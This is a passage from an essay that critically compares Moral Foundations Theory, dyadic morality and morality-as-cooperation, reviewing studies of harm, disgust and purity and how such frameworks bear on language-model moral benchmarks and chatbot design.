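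They therefore accept that cultures moralize different things. They also accept, in some form, MFT's four claims that morality is partly innate, culturally learned, intuitive and plural. The disagreement is about whether each kind of concern has its own psychological mechanism.

Hester, Payne and Gray (2017) tested the template with a made-up verb. Participants read under time pressure that John "gished" Mary, and judged how immoral this was. They condemned John more if he did it intentionally than by accident, and more if Mary cried than if she laughed. Since "gish" means nothing, the judgements must have come from the signs of harm around it. But Haidt and his colleagues already agree that harm is enough to make people condemn an act. The experiment does not show whether people also condemn acts in which they see no harm.

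People also infer harm from wrongness, which Gray and Schein call dyadic completion. Once people judge an act wrong, they tend to fill in the missing part of the template. For example, they hold a driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he had an innocent reason to hurry. Rottman and colleagues (2015) taught seven-year-olds about odd new actions, such as people covering their heads with sticks. Children who heard that an action was harmful judged it wrong, even three months later. Those told only that it was "just wrong" came to associate it with harm.

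Because the two processes reinforce each other, a small initial worry about an act can grow into strong condemnation. This also makes the theory harder to test. If people see harm in whatever they condemn, ratings of harm and wrongness will correlate even if the condemnation came first, as Haidt's intuitionism would predict. Only a study that separates perceived harm and condemnation in time, or changes one and measures the effect on the other, can show which came first.

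### Harmless wrongs

Participants who read Haidt's story of two siblings who have sex may not have believed that the act was harmless, although the story was supposed to show that people condemn acts they know to be harmless. In the study by Haidt, Koller and Dias, 59 per cent of adults identified a victim of consensual incest. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) asked people directly whether they believed that the siblings' night together would have no bad consequences, and found that they did not. Gray and Schein compare this to a fear of flying, because someone who is afraid of crashing but is not allowed to mention danger will also run out of reasons.

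The siblings story is therefore poor evidence that people condemn acts without perceiving harm. It isn't good evidence for Gray's theory either, because people who already condemn incest have a motive to doubt that it could be harmless.

Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) tested whether people see harm at once or invent it later. Participants rated how immoral various acts were and whether those acts had victims. Some acts were plainly harmful, such as murder, some plainly harmless, such as taking the bus, and some offensive but supposedly harmless, such as rubbing faeces on a Bible. Half of the participants had plenty of time and were told to think carefully, while the others had to answer quickly from the gut. Those who had to hurry saw more harm. If people only invented harm afterwards to justify their judgements, those with more time should have seen more of it.

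In a related experiment, participants read about acts such as Bible desecration and necrophilia and then looked at pictures of children. They saw more suffering in the children's faces than other participants did, but not more boredom, so reading about the acts had not simply put them in a worse mood.

These results count against the view that talk of harm is always slow rationalization. They do not show that harm produces the condemnation, because dyadic completion could also take less than a second. The picture experiment tests completion, since the offensive act comes first and the perceived suffering follows. In a 2015 reply to Gray on the Society for Personality and Social Psychology's blog, Haidt, Graham and Peter Ditto accepted completion but objected to the further claim that harm explains all moral judgement.

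### Strange scenarios and mild ones

Some studies have found that people judge purity violations differently from harmful acts. In Young and Saxe (2011), people condemned murder much more than accidental killing, but they condemned intentional incest only somewhat more than accidental incest, such as sex between siblings who do not know they are related. If intention matters less for purity, the mind may process purity separately from harm.

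Gray and Keeney (2015) offered a simpler explanation. They found that standard purity scenarios, which include selling one's soul and rolling around in urine, are stranger and milder than standard harm scenarios. People condemn murder more than incest, so an innocent intention can reduce their condemnation of murder by more. Strangeness could also explain why people think badly of the character of someone who commits a purity violation. When Gray and Keeney replaced the researchers' scenarios with impure acts that participants had suggested, such as prostitution and pornography, the apparent differences between purity and harm disappeared.

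A difference between responses to two sets of scenarios isn't evidence for two mechanisms unless the sets are equally severe and equally strange. This also applies to tests of AI systems. For example, one purity scene in the Moral Foundations Vignettes involves eating pizza off a corpse. A model that rates this scene as only mildly wrong may give little weight to purity, or it may treat the scene as bizarre and inconsequential.

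Replacing the scenarios removed their strangeness, but it probably also removed some of the difference between purity and harm. Many people think that prostitution and pornography exploit women, so these replacements have much more obvious victims than selling one's soul does.

Gray and Keeney also found that ratings of harm and impurity correlated at more than 0.87, so each accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the other. People rated ordinary abuse as more "impure" than a man having sex with a dead chicken. They may have only one moral scale in mind, or they may use "impure" as a general word for very bad, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

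### Disgust and condemnation

In MFT, disgust is the characteristic emotion of the purity foundation. Haidt and Hersh (2001) wrote that disgust and discomfort drive people to condemn sexual acts, and that people later justify the condemnation by citing harm. Schein, Ritter and Gray, in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* (2016), proposed instead that disgusting acts seem wrong only to the extent that they seem harmful.

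They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of disgust on condemnation into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here a is how much perceived harm rises with disgust, and b is how much condemnation rises with perceived harm among people who are equally disgusted. In the study of same-sex marriage, a was 0.43 and b was 0.54. Their product is 0.23, and the total effect of disgust on condemnation was 0.32, so perceived harm accounted for about 72 per cent of the effect.

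| What people judged | Participants | Total effect of disgust | Part through perceived harm | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 169 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Religious statements, such as "God does not exist" | 145 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| 16 disgusting acts with no obvious victim | 169 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The studies used different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. The last study also found an indirect effect of 0.18 through how weird the acts seemed. The direct effect was small but statistically significant in that study, and not significant in the other two.

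The same-sex marriage study measured perceived harm with a questionnaire about whether the world is dangerous. One item reads that chaos and anarchy could erupt any day now. Someone can agree with that without thinking that gay couples hurt anybody, so the study shows at most that people who feel threatened in general are more likely to condemn same-sex marriage. In the study of religious statements, anger accounted for 0.45 of the total effect of 0.72, nearly as much as harm did, so harm may not have a special role in moral judgement.

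The direction of the effect is also uncertain. If Haidt and Hersh are right that disgust causes condemnation, which then causes people to see harm, ratings of harm would partly reflect condemnation, and controlling for them would still shrink the direct effect of disgust. Schein and colleagues did test a reversed model, but it placed disgust between harm and condemnation, which is not what Haidt and Hersh proposed. Schein and colleagues acknowledge that mediation does not establish causes.

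Experiments that induce disgust are better evidence on this point. Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined the published experiments in which researchers made participants feel disgust from a source unrelated to the act they were judging. The effect on condemnation was small, and it was no longer statistically significant after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. By contrast, telling participants that an act had made others suffer clearly increased condemnation. These results weaken the claim that disgust in general drives moral judgement. Disgust at the act itself could still matter, and a concern with purity could exist even if disgust did not cause it.

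The dispute has also extended to genetically modified food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) found that 71 per cent of Americans who opposed it wanted it banned no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks. They concluded that most opponents were moral absolutists, moved by disgust rather than by consequences. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data for the 366 absolutists and found that perceived risk accounted for over 30 times as much of the variation in their support for regulation as disgust did.

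That ratio depends on what one tries to predict. People can want a product regulated because it is risky without thinking it immoral, so measuring support for regulation favours risk as an explanation. When Gray and Schein predicted opposition among all participants, the standardized coefficients were 0.74 for risk, 0.80 for anger and 0.54 for disgust. Disgust was the best predictor of which opponents called themselves absolutists. However, Gray and Schein argue persuasively that absolutist statements are hard to take at face value. Most people would also say that child prostitution should be banned no matter how great the benefits, but they say so because they can't imagine it without harm to children.

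Constructionist psychologists have a more basic doubt about purity. They hold that the mind assembles emotions from simpler ingredients, such as unpleasant feeling, arousal and a concept of what is happening. On this view, "disgust" is a label for many different experiences, so there is no single emotion for a purity mechanism to use. Kollareth and colleagues (2023) concluded that the purity domain itself is neither clearly distinct from other moral concerns nor uniform. The problems with MFQ-2 also suggest this, since its purity scale is largely about sexual restraint and works differently from country to country.

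### Liberals and conservatives

If everybody uses the same template, liberals and conservatives should agree that harmful acts are wrong but disagree about which acts are harmful. Schein and Gray (2015) tested this in seven experiments. In one, 100 people wrote down the first morally wrong act that came to mind, and over 90 per cent of both liberals and conservatives named something harmful, such as murder, theft or adultery. In another, people chose the worse of two acts, such as burning their country's flag in private and secretly pledging to hire only people of their own race. Conservatives condemned disloyal acts more than liberals did, but they also thought these acts did more harm.

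The list of first examples is weaker evidence than it looks. MFT assigns marital fidelity to fairness, and adultery is also a betrayal, so counting it as harm assumes part of what the experiment was meant to show. The choices between two acts are better evidence that politics and perceived harm are correlated, but they again don't show which causes the other.

In their SPSP reply, Haidt, Graham and Ditto object mainly to how Schein and Gray looked for political differences. The samples had only around 100 people or fewer, and Schein and Gray counted everyone who was not a liberal as a conservative. That included moderates, and probably libertarians and people with no interest in politics who had chosen the midpoint of the scale. Both choices make real differences harder to detect. With 50 people on each side, a study will miss a true difference of 0.4 standard deviations about half the time.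 Schein and Gray's failure to find many differences is therefore weak evidence against the much larger surveys of 2009.

Haidt and his co-authors concede that people judge by harm more often than by the other foundations, certainly in Western societies and perhaps in traditional ones too, and that their own writings sometimes gave a different impression. But harm can be the most common moral concern without being the only one. They also say that fairness repeatedly emerged in Schein and Gray's own data as a concern that did not reduce to harm.

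### What "module" means

Much of the dispute is about what "module" means. In the strong sense, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a module is a mental system that responds to one kind of input and is unaffected by anything else the person knows. The visual system is a common example, because an optical illusion persists even after people learn that it is one. Gray and Schein interpret MFT as claiming that the foundations are modules in this sense. If purity and care were separate modules, an act that violated only purity should trigger only the purity module, just as sugar tastes sweet and not salty. Since people see harm in purity violations and impurity in harmful acts, Gray and Schein conclude that the foundations cannot be modules.

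Haidt, Graham and Ditto answer that they never claimed this. They follow the anthropologists Dan Sperber and Lawrence Hirschfeld, who use "module" in a weaker sense, to mean an inborn readiness to learn about a certain kind of thing, which experience then develops. Haidt and Joseph wrote in 2007 that readers who disliked modules could think of each foundation as a preparedness to learn, like young monkeys' readiness to fear snakes. On this view, an adult raised in a particular culture may well react to one act with several concerns at once.

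Both sides can find support in the published record. Haidt called modules "little switches in the brains of all animals" in 2012, and Graham and colleagues placed themselves near the strong end of the range in 2013. But the weaker version was in print in 2007, so it was not invented as a retreat after Gray's criticism. The high correlations between harm and purity weaken the comparison with taste receptors, which are separate, much more than they weaken the four claims that Graham and colleagues say the theory rests on.

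The weaker version is harder to test, and Gray and Schein object that almost any result would fit it. Their objection is fair for studies of adults, but studies of children could still test the weaker version. Researchers could teach children two new rules that are equally harmless to break, one about contamination and one about something arbitrary. If the children moralized the contamination rule more readily, without coming to believe that breaking it hurt anyone, the result would support a separate readiness to moralize purity. It would not settle whether that readiness is innate, which Suhler and Churchland doubt.

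### How far harm can stretch

Dyadic morality has a similar problem. Haidt, Graham and Ditto object that Gray's "harm" covers any personal, group, institutional or spiritual offence, so impurity counts as harm to the soul and disrespect as harm to authority. Gray and Schein accept that people can treat a value as if it were a victim. One of Shweder's Indian participants said that a widow who eats "hot" food will lose her sanctity and suffer for it. If "this act is impure" can always be restated as "this act harms purity", the theory renames purity judgements without explaining them.

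In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro and Tannenbaum found the simplicity of the dyad attractive but doubted that it could account for several recent findings. In one, people thought that a man who beat his girlfriend's cat had a worse character than one who beat his girlfriend, although they considered beating the woman the worse act. Gray and Schein reply that cruelty to a cat suggests a greater general capacity for harm, and participants did expect the cat-beater to enjoy the suffering of others. That may be right, but if the theory can count harm somebody might do later, its defenders can answer nearly every counterexample.

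Gray and Schein make the same complaint about MFT. If purity means a tendency to condemn unusual sex, then saying that people condemn unusual sex because of purity explains nothing. Both theories avoid this problem only when researchers measure the supposed cause separately from the condemnation. Dyadic morality avoids it in the experiments with the invented verb and with the seven-year-olds, where the researchers supplied the harm themselves, but not in studies where participants rate the harm and the wrongness of the same act side by side.

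Some evidence suggests that harm alone does not explain moral judgement. When other psychologists asked people to appraise acts in several ways, injustice mattered a great deal to their moral judgements, and in some of the studies impurity and disrespect for authority contributed substantially too. Buchtel and colleagues (2015) found that Chinese participants applied their word for "immoral" more readily to uncivil acts than to harmful ones. Schein and colleagues suspect a translation problem, because the same participants called it less immoral to murder an old woman than to refuse her a seat on the bus. It's hard to believe that they really thought so. But if the nearest Chinese word for "immoral" is mainly about civility, a theory of what English speakers call immoral may not explain morality everywhere.

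Gray and his colleagues have shown that people see harm quickly and in many acts that researchers had called harmless, and that much of the older evidence for a separate purity mechanism was confounded. They have not shown that every moral judgement depends on perceived harm.

### Weights or victims

If Gray is right, most moral disagreement is about who or what can be harmed, which a moral profile doesn't record. Suppose two users of a chatbot have identical scores on all five foundations, with care the highest. One believes that a ten-week-old fetus is a vulnerable baby and the other that it is a mass of cells. They will disagree about abortion, and the chatbot can't work out from their scores which side each of them takes.

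Haidt, Graham and Ditto would ask why the two users see harm in different places, since a concern with purity or authority might be the reason. More recently, Jake Womick, Gray and colleagues have begun to measure these perceptions directly by asking people how vulnerable they consider various targets, including the environment, minorities, the police and God. The answers usually predicted moral judgements better than moral foundations scores did. Gray has a stake in that result, but it suggests that a questionnaire about victims would capture something the MFQ misses.

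Profiles could still be useful if Gray is right. He and Schein accept the foundations as descriptive categories, like genres of music. A researcher can find that a chatbot condemns disloyalty less than most Egyptians do without knowing what mechanism produces the Egyptians' judgements. Predicting what those Egyptians would think of a new case is harder, because their judgement may depend on whom they believe it would hurt.

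The theories also suggest different ways for a company to handle disagreement. In SPSP's *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Schein and Gray describe a Southern Baptist preacher who thanked them for recognizing that his congregation opposed gay marriage because they thought it harmful. On their account, a chatbot talking to a member of that congregation should ask what harm he expects and to whom, rather than assume that he gives more weight to purity. But unlike the weight someone gives to purity, a belief about harm can be factually wrong. The inventor of Kellogg's cereal condemned masturbation because he thought it did more damage than plague or war, and a chatbot that adopted its users' perceptions of harm would also adopt mistakes like this.

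## How many foundations there are

The psychologists who developed MFT don't know how many moral foundations there are. Graham and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there may be "74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only 5", borrowing most of the numbers from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. They were sure only that there is more than one, and they expected their own list of five to change within a few years.

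In 2007 the researchers offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate a further foundation, or show that they should merge or drop any of the existing five. Nobody won the full prize, which required both a theoretical argument and evidence, but three entries received $500 each. John Jost proposed liberty. Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste, especially when a group is working towards a common goal. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership, which she had found to be an issue even among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. The researchers were also considering honesty, because when people were asked what they felt guilty about, they mentioned dishonesty more than anything else.

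Others wanted to divide the existing foundations differently. Ravi Iyer, one of Graham's co-authors, questioned whether loyalty and authority were worth separating, since both involve putting the group before oneself. Another researcher suggested splitting purity into separate concerns about sex and food.

Graham and colleagues compare counting moral foundations to counting planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun, and astronomers reserve the word "planet" for the most important ones. The number of foundations would then be partly a matter of convention, because somebody has to decide how important a concern must be to count as a foundation. Graham and colleagues also compare foundations to stone platforms on which each society builds differently. This suggests that there is a definite number to discover, and they never quite choose between the two comparisons.

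### Five criteria for a foundation

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, so in 2013 Graham and colleagues published criteria for adding to it. They modeled these on the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions. Ekman had started with six emotions and later thought 17 might qualify. The researchers use fairness to illustrate each criterion.

1. People condemn violations that don't affect them. College roommates, for example, gossip about anyone who takes more than their share.
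2. Violations provoke a quick emotional reaction. A child who receives less than another child often shows it on their face within a second.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though some cultures may suppress it. Nobody has found a society that does not care about reciprocity. Hunter-gatherer societies count for more here, because their way of life may be closer to the one in which the foundations evolved.
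4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, from other primates or from children too young to have been taught. Infants notice when someone divides things unfairly between two other people.
5. An existing evolutionary theory explains how the concern benefited the individuals who had it. For fairness, this is Robert Trivers's 1971 theory of reciprocal altruism, in which those who return favours and punish cheats do better than those who don't.

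A new candidate must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

Graham and colleagues think that fairness meets all five criteria extremely well. That is generous on the fourth criterion, since they also describe the evidence from other primates as mostly anecdotal and the laboratory results as disputed. Purity does worse, since they know of no evidence for it in other primates or in infants. They presume that it evolved last, perhaps alongside religion. They point to "cooties", a game about contagion that children play from the age of seven or eight without any encouragement from adults, but by that age children have learned a great deal from adults about dirt and germs.

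So purity remains on the list even though it doesn't meet one of the five criteria, and the researchers don't say how many a new foundation would have to meet. If they required all five, they would have to remove purity. A lower standard might admit several of the candidates they were still studying.

### Liberty and the two kinds of fairness

Liberty came closest to being added to the original five foundations. Haidt suggested it as a sixth in 2012, to account for people's anger at bullies and tyrants. Studies of libertarians had also raised the question of whether their attachment to liberty was a separate moral concern. But neither MFQ-1 nor MFQ-2 has a liberty scale. "Six foundations" can therefore mean either the original five plus liberty or the MFQ-2 list, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality.

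The split reversed the researchers' earlier position. In 2013 they argued that equality was not a separate foundation, because proportionality requires equal shares when everyone has contributed equally. They thought anger at political inequality might belong to liberty. In 2023 Atari and colleagues, who include Graham and Haidt, made equality a foundation.

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2013) objected that MFT ignored inequality across a whole society, and people's willingness to reduce it even when their own group would lose by it. This concern doesn't fit neatly into either the individualizing or the binding foundations, because it is about groups but doesn't involve loyalty or obedience. Graham and colleagues had answered a similar objection by saying that social justice is about a group's members rather than the group itself. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain why the questionnaire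 should leave social justice out.

The other criticism came from Meindl and colleagues (2019), who analysed a wide range of measures of people's motives for justice and their preferences about redistribution. They found that a belief in equality, which went with a focus on society's well-being, was separable from a belief in proportionality, which went with a focus on power in society. Someone can therefore think that hard workers deserve more and also want to reduce inequality, or may care little about either.

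Suppose two sisters run a shop that makes a profit of 900 euros in a week when one worked 60 hours and the other 30. Each sister gets 450 euros under equality, but under proportionality the one who worked more gets 600 and the other gets 300. People who prefer different divisions could have the same fairness score on MFQ-1, so the score would not help a chatbot advise the sisters.

Separating equality from proportionality therefore clearly helps predict moral judgements. The evidence that they are separate innate foundations is much weaker, because Meindl and colleagues studied what people believe about justice, not how they come to believe it. Iyer had noticed that concern about equality often comes from caring about other people. If so, equality may be the care foundation applied to money.

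### An objection to the whole method

Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropology researcher at Oxford, thinks adding and splitting foundations one at a time is the wrong approach. In *What's Wrong with Moral Foundations Theory*, published in Behavioral Scientist, he objects that the list wasn't derived from a theory of cooperation, so MFT can't predict which other concerns to look for. He argues that it omits four of the best-established kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, returning favours, displaying bravery or generosity, and respecting what others already possess. He also thinks two of the five foundations don't belong. Care, he says, is too general, because people care for children, friends and strangers for different reasons. Purity is about avoiding disease, which is no more a problem of cooperation than avoiding predators is.

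Curry overstates some of this. Graham and colleagues require an existing evolutionary theory for every foundation, and for care they cite kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. But Curry is right that the questionnaires largely fail to reflect kin selection. MFQ-1 has only two items about family, one under fairness and the other under loyalty, and neither questionnaire has a family scale.

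His objection to purity is harder to answer, because Haidt defines moral systems by their function of restraining selfishness and making cooperation possible. Haidt and Joseph themselves called purity an odd corner of morality, since it isn't about how people treat each other. Food taboos might help a group cooperate by showing who belongs to it, but then purity would be part of loyalty. Haidt could instead widen his definition of morality, which would greatly weaken the objection.

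### Morality as cooperation

Curry's alternative, morality-as-cooperation, starts from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's outcome depends on what others do. In some of these situations, called non-zero-sum games, both sides can gain. There are several kinds of non-zero-sum games, with different solutions. According to the theory, human morality is the collection of solutions that evolution and culture have found. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) describes seven such solutions.

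| Moral domain | Problem | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Whom to help at a cost to oneself | Help relatives, who share one's genes |
| Group loyalty | Everyone gains if people act together | Follow local conventions and stand by the group |
| Reciprocity | Some people take benefits and give nothing back | Return favours and retaliate against cheats |
| Bravery | Fights over resources injure both sides | Display strength, so that rivals give way |
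| Respect | Fights over resources injure both sides | Defer to those who are stronger or of higher rank |
| Fairness | Two sides want something they could divide | Divide it or compromise |
| Property | Two sides want something that one already has | Leave it with the one who has it |

The property row shows how a moral rule can come out of a game. Suppose two birds want a nesting site worth 4 points, and the loser of a fight over it gets −10. If both birds always fight, each wins half the time and averages (4 − 10) ÷ 2 = −3. If both follow the rule "fight if you were there first, otherwise give way", one gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each averages 2 if it arrives first half the time. Among birds that follow the rule, a bird that always fights gets 4 when it arrives first but averages −3 when it arrives second, so its overall average is only 0.5. The rule can therefore survive without anyone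 to enforce it.

The theory predicts that people in every culture will approve of all seven kinds of behaviour, except when small-scale cooperation gets in the way of larger-scale cooperation. Loyalty among bank robbers is an example of this exception.

To test the prediction, Curry and colleagues searched an archive of anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, chosen to represent every region of the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality from 603 sources and looked for signs that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one account admire a person who steals openly, because it shows he isn't afraid. But seven other paragraphs describe the Chuuk as valuing respect for property.

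Researchers found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies, of family in 47, of group loyalty in 44, of reciprocity in 43, of respect in 35, of bravery in 32 and of fairness in only 9. Not finding a value is weak evidence that a society lacked it, because researchers found more of the seven values in societies that anthropologists had written more about.

The result is strong evidence against the view that any of these behaviours is a virtue in one place and a vice in another. But the figure of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it sounds, because the coders counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and words like "brave" are already compliments. The archive also doesn't measure how strongly people hold each value. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies ranked the seven quite differently, with some putting family before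 the group and others doing the reverse.

The study also doesn't show that the seven domains cover all of morality, because the coders looked for nothing else. For example, an independent coder who did not know the hypothesis found far more examples of fairness than Curry and Mullins did, because that coder included sharing in general, while they included only the division of disputed resources. The coders' agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.14 for fairness and 0.58 overall. They settled the disagreement by leaving out general sharing, although the archive contained ample praise for it. They often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or strangers. But kindness that isn't restricted to any of these groups is very close to what MFT calls care, so the coding rules excluded some of the best evidence for a foundation that Curry wants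 to abolish.

Paul Bloom, a psychologist at Yale, makes a related point in a comment published with the study. He argues that showing morality is cooperation also requires showing that people don't moralize anything else, and he thinks they plainly do. Every culture has moral views about sex, and most people care what happens to the body of someone they loved. Bloom doubts that people outraged by a man having sex with a pig are upset because he is a bad cooperator. He adds that punching a stranger in the face would be wrong anywhere, and that it's hard to say which of the seven domains it violates. Curry and colleagues acknowledge that chastity and some forms of purity came up in their material, and leave open whether cooperation can explain them.

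Bloom also asks what would refute the theory. Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thieves as a case where one kind of cooperation, the display of boldness, outweighed another. This explanation is reasonable for a single case, but a researcher could explain almost any counterexample the same way.

The study strengthens the case for adding ownership to MFT. People in nearly all the societies studied value respect for property, many animals recognize prior possession, and evolutionary theorists have explained why doing so is advantageous. The case for innate preparedness is stronger for ownership than for purity. Honour has a weaker claim to be a foundation, because it seems to combine several concerns. A man who fights someone for insulting his sister may be acting from family duty, a wish to look brave and a belief about female chastity. Curry and colleagues treat research on honour among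 American and Turkish students as evidence about bravery.

Curry has also developed a questionnaire with a scale for each of the seven domains. He says that, unlike MFQ-1, it separates family from group loyalty and reciprocity from fairness, though his Behavioral Scientist article gives no figures to support this. Even if he is right, the questionnaire would still miss some moral concerns, such as a Hindu user's objection to an impure meal.

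Another proposal is to replace the list of scores with a network of each person's moral ideas, linking those that support or conflict with each other. One student might connect keeping her sister's secret with being a good sister, and another might connect it with lying to her father. They could have identical scores for loyalty and still give opposite advice about keeping the secret. But a company with a million users would find their networks much harder to average than their scores.

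### Sixty values or six foundations

Studies of morality in language models rely almost exclusively on MFT, according to *MOSAIC*, a benchmark that also covers social values and personality. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared MFT's categories with a much longer list they built from people's own reasons.

The researchers started with posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One person with two children asked whether it was all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school despite being able to afford it. Since language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit, the researchers had a model rewrite each post in neutral language and kept only the 7.2 per cent that the same model no longer recognized as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements (about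 32 per dilemma), each with a reason.

The researchers then asked ten language models for the same number of judgements and reasons. They measured the gap between the percentage of people who judged the behaviour acceptable and the percentage of model answers that did. The smallest average gap, 22 percentage points, came from a "council" that pooled answers from several models. The gap was largest where people disagreed most, because the models tended to settle on a single verdict.

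To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used software to extract 3,783 expressions of value and group similar ones, then had five people tidy up the groups into a list of 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's ten most common. Nine values appeared in both top tens. Autonomy came first for both, with 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. Part of this difference is unsurprising, since 32 strangers will give more varied reasons than a model that answers the same question 32 times. But a chatbot that talks to millions of people gives all of them advice based on the same narrow range of values.

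Autonomy is not one of MFT's original five foundations. Its nearest equivalent is liberty, the candidate foundation that neither questionnaire measures. Honesty, another candidate, is also in the top ten for both people and models.

Russo and colleagues next tried to make the models' judgements more varied with a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling, which uses only instructions and leaves the models unchanged.

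1. Count how often people mention each of the 60 values across all the dilemmas.
2. Adjust these frequencies for each topic, since people may appeal to different values in disputes about work and about marriage. A number called α controls how closely each topic follows the overall frequencies.
3. For each dilemma, draw as many random profiles from its topic's frequencies as there were human judgements. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
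4. Give the model one profile at a time and tell it to judge the dilemma entirely by those weights.

The profiles contain no information about how people judged the particular dilemma. For comparison, the researchers also built profiles from six foundations, the original five plus liberty. In one version, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to a foundation, and in the other, the researchers weighted the foundations using a dictionary of over 3,000 scored words.

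| Method | Average gap, 1,618 dilemmas | Average gap, 300 new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 22 points | 24 points |
| Profiles of 60 values | 8 points | 11 points |
| Profiles of six foundations | No improvement on earlier methods | Not reported |

Russo and colleagues give no separate figure for the six-foundation profiles. Since neither version improved on the existing methods, the gap was presumably still at least 22 points.

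The gain from the 60 values probably doesn't come just from adding randomness to the instructions. The gap was 18.2 points with α set to 1, which makes the profiles most erratic, and 8.0 with α set to 10. However, 10 was also the best of the five settings on these same dilemmas, so the 11 points on new dilemmas is a better guide to how well the method works.

Russo and colleagues conclude that the six foundations are too broad to guide a model, and the graduate school dilemma suggests why. "Family" is a reason to pay for the brother and "child welfare" is a reason to save the money, but both could count as care, so a profile that lists only "care" wouldn't favour either choice.

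The comparison was uneven, though. The researchers took the 60 values from the same forum they tested them on, and even the 300 new dilemmas came from it. The list includes punctuality and convenience, which GPT-4 had to assign to a moral foundation, but has no entry for purity. A list drawn from an Egyptian forum about religious life would surely have one. The dictionary version may also have had the same problem as the study of sermons, where counting words out of context gave misleading results.

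We can't infer the number of foundations from these findings, because the 60 values are labels for the reasons people give, and one innate readiness could underlie many of them. The findings do suggest that a company that wants its chatbot to predict how people will judge everyday conflicts needs more detail than six scores provide.

The figures may overstate the benefit to users, because a user normally sees one answer rather than 32. Russo and colleagues therefore combined several profiles into a single reply and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary one. People rated the combined reply 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for openness to different perspectives, but preferred it only 51.6 per cent of the time.

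*Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* also found mixed results for foundation profiles. It gave three models 64 moral profiles and checked whether the actions they chose in 616 scenarios matched their stated values. The profiles did not consistently close the gap between values and actions, and how well they worked depended heavily on the model. The models had only about one to three billion parameters, so larger ones might follow a profile more reliably.

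## Whether the foundations are innate and stable

A company that surveys the public and adjusts its chatbot to the results needs the scores to still describe the same people a few years later. According to MFT, evolution has made people ready from birth to learn certain moral concerns, which leaves plenty of room for change. Political scientists who surveyed the same people twice found that moral foundations scores were less stable than political views, though Haidt thinks the questionnaire they used was at fault.

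### The first draft

Graham and colleagues use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience", and they compare it to a first draft, an analogy they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus. Genes write the draft, beginning in the womb and continuing through childhood, and experience revises it, mostly in childhood but to some extent in adulthood too. If many of the same moral ideas turn up all over the world in different words, a common draft is a reasonable explanation.

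In Mineka and Cook's 1988 experiment, young monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers, although the lesson was the same for both. A learning mechanism that treated all objects alike would have produced both fears or neither. The experiment is therefore a good model for how a moral foundation could be innate and still depend on learning.

Dan Sperber, whose weaker sense of "module" MFT's defenders adopted, describes how such a readiness could develop into adult abilities. In his account, children start with "learning modules", inborn templates that generate more specialized abilities as they grow. He draws on research into songbirds, which have to hear adults before they can sing properly but learn the song of their own species more readily than the songs of others. Years of bowing could similarly turn the Hindu girl's general readiness to notice rank into a feeling of deference, a habit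 of movement and knowledge of whom to bow to. But the example is weak evidence for such a readiness, because children who practise bowing every day would learn to bow even if they weren't born with it.

### Suhler and Churchland's objections

In 2011 the philosophers Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland accepted some of MFT's general ideas but judged it inadequate as a scientific account of morality. They argued that its defenders used "innate" and "module" in confusing ways. Haidt and Joseph replied the same year in *How moral foundations theory succeeded in building on sand*. Two years later, Graham and colleagues, including Haidt, answered that critics like Suhler and Churchland take "innate" to mean hardwired or insensitive to the environment, which MFT's defenders don't. This clears up the definition, but it doesn't supply the evidence a sceptic would want that anything is organized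 in advance of experience.

Suhler and Churchland also thought the list of foundations contrived. They said that it ignored equally good candidates, and that the contents of a foundation might differ substantially between groups. The five criteria of 2013 partly address the complaint about candidates. The point about contents has held up better, because researchers later found that loyalty to a group was distinct from loyalty to a country on MFQ-2, and that people in different countries understood the purity statements differently. Sperber's account allows for such variation, since one template can generate different abilities in different places. But if the contents can vary without limit, "loyalty" may be only a label that psychologists have given to several unrelated habits.

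Suhler and Churchland's remaining objection was that separate modules, and sharp boundaries between foundations, don't fit what is known about how the brain is organized and develops. Graham and colleagues answer that a module only has to be specialized for a task, not occupy a fixed place in the brain, and that people can accept MFT without accepting any particular view of the brain. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, go further and call the debate about whether the mind consists of modules ill-posed. If they are right, the objection loses much of its force. But if MFT is compatible with any view of the brain, brain research can't support it either, so the evidence for innateness has to come from how people learn and behave.

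### What the softer claim predicts

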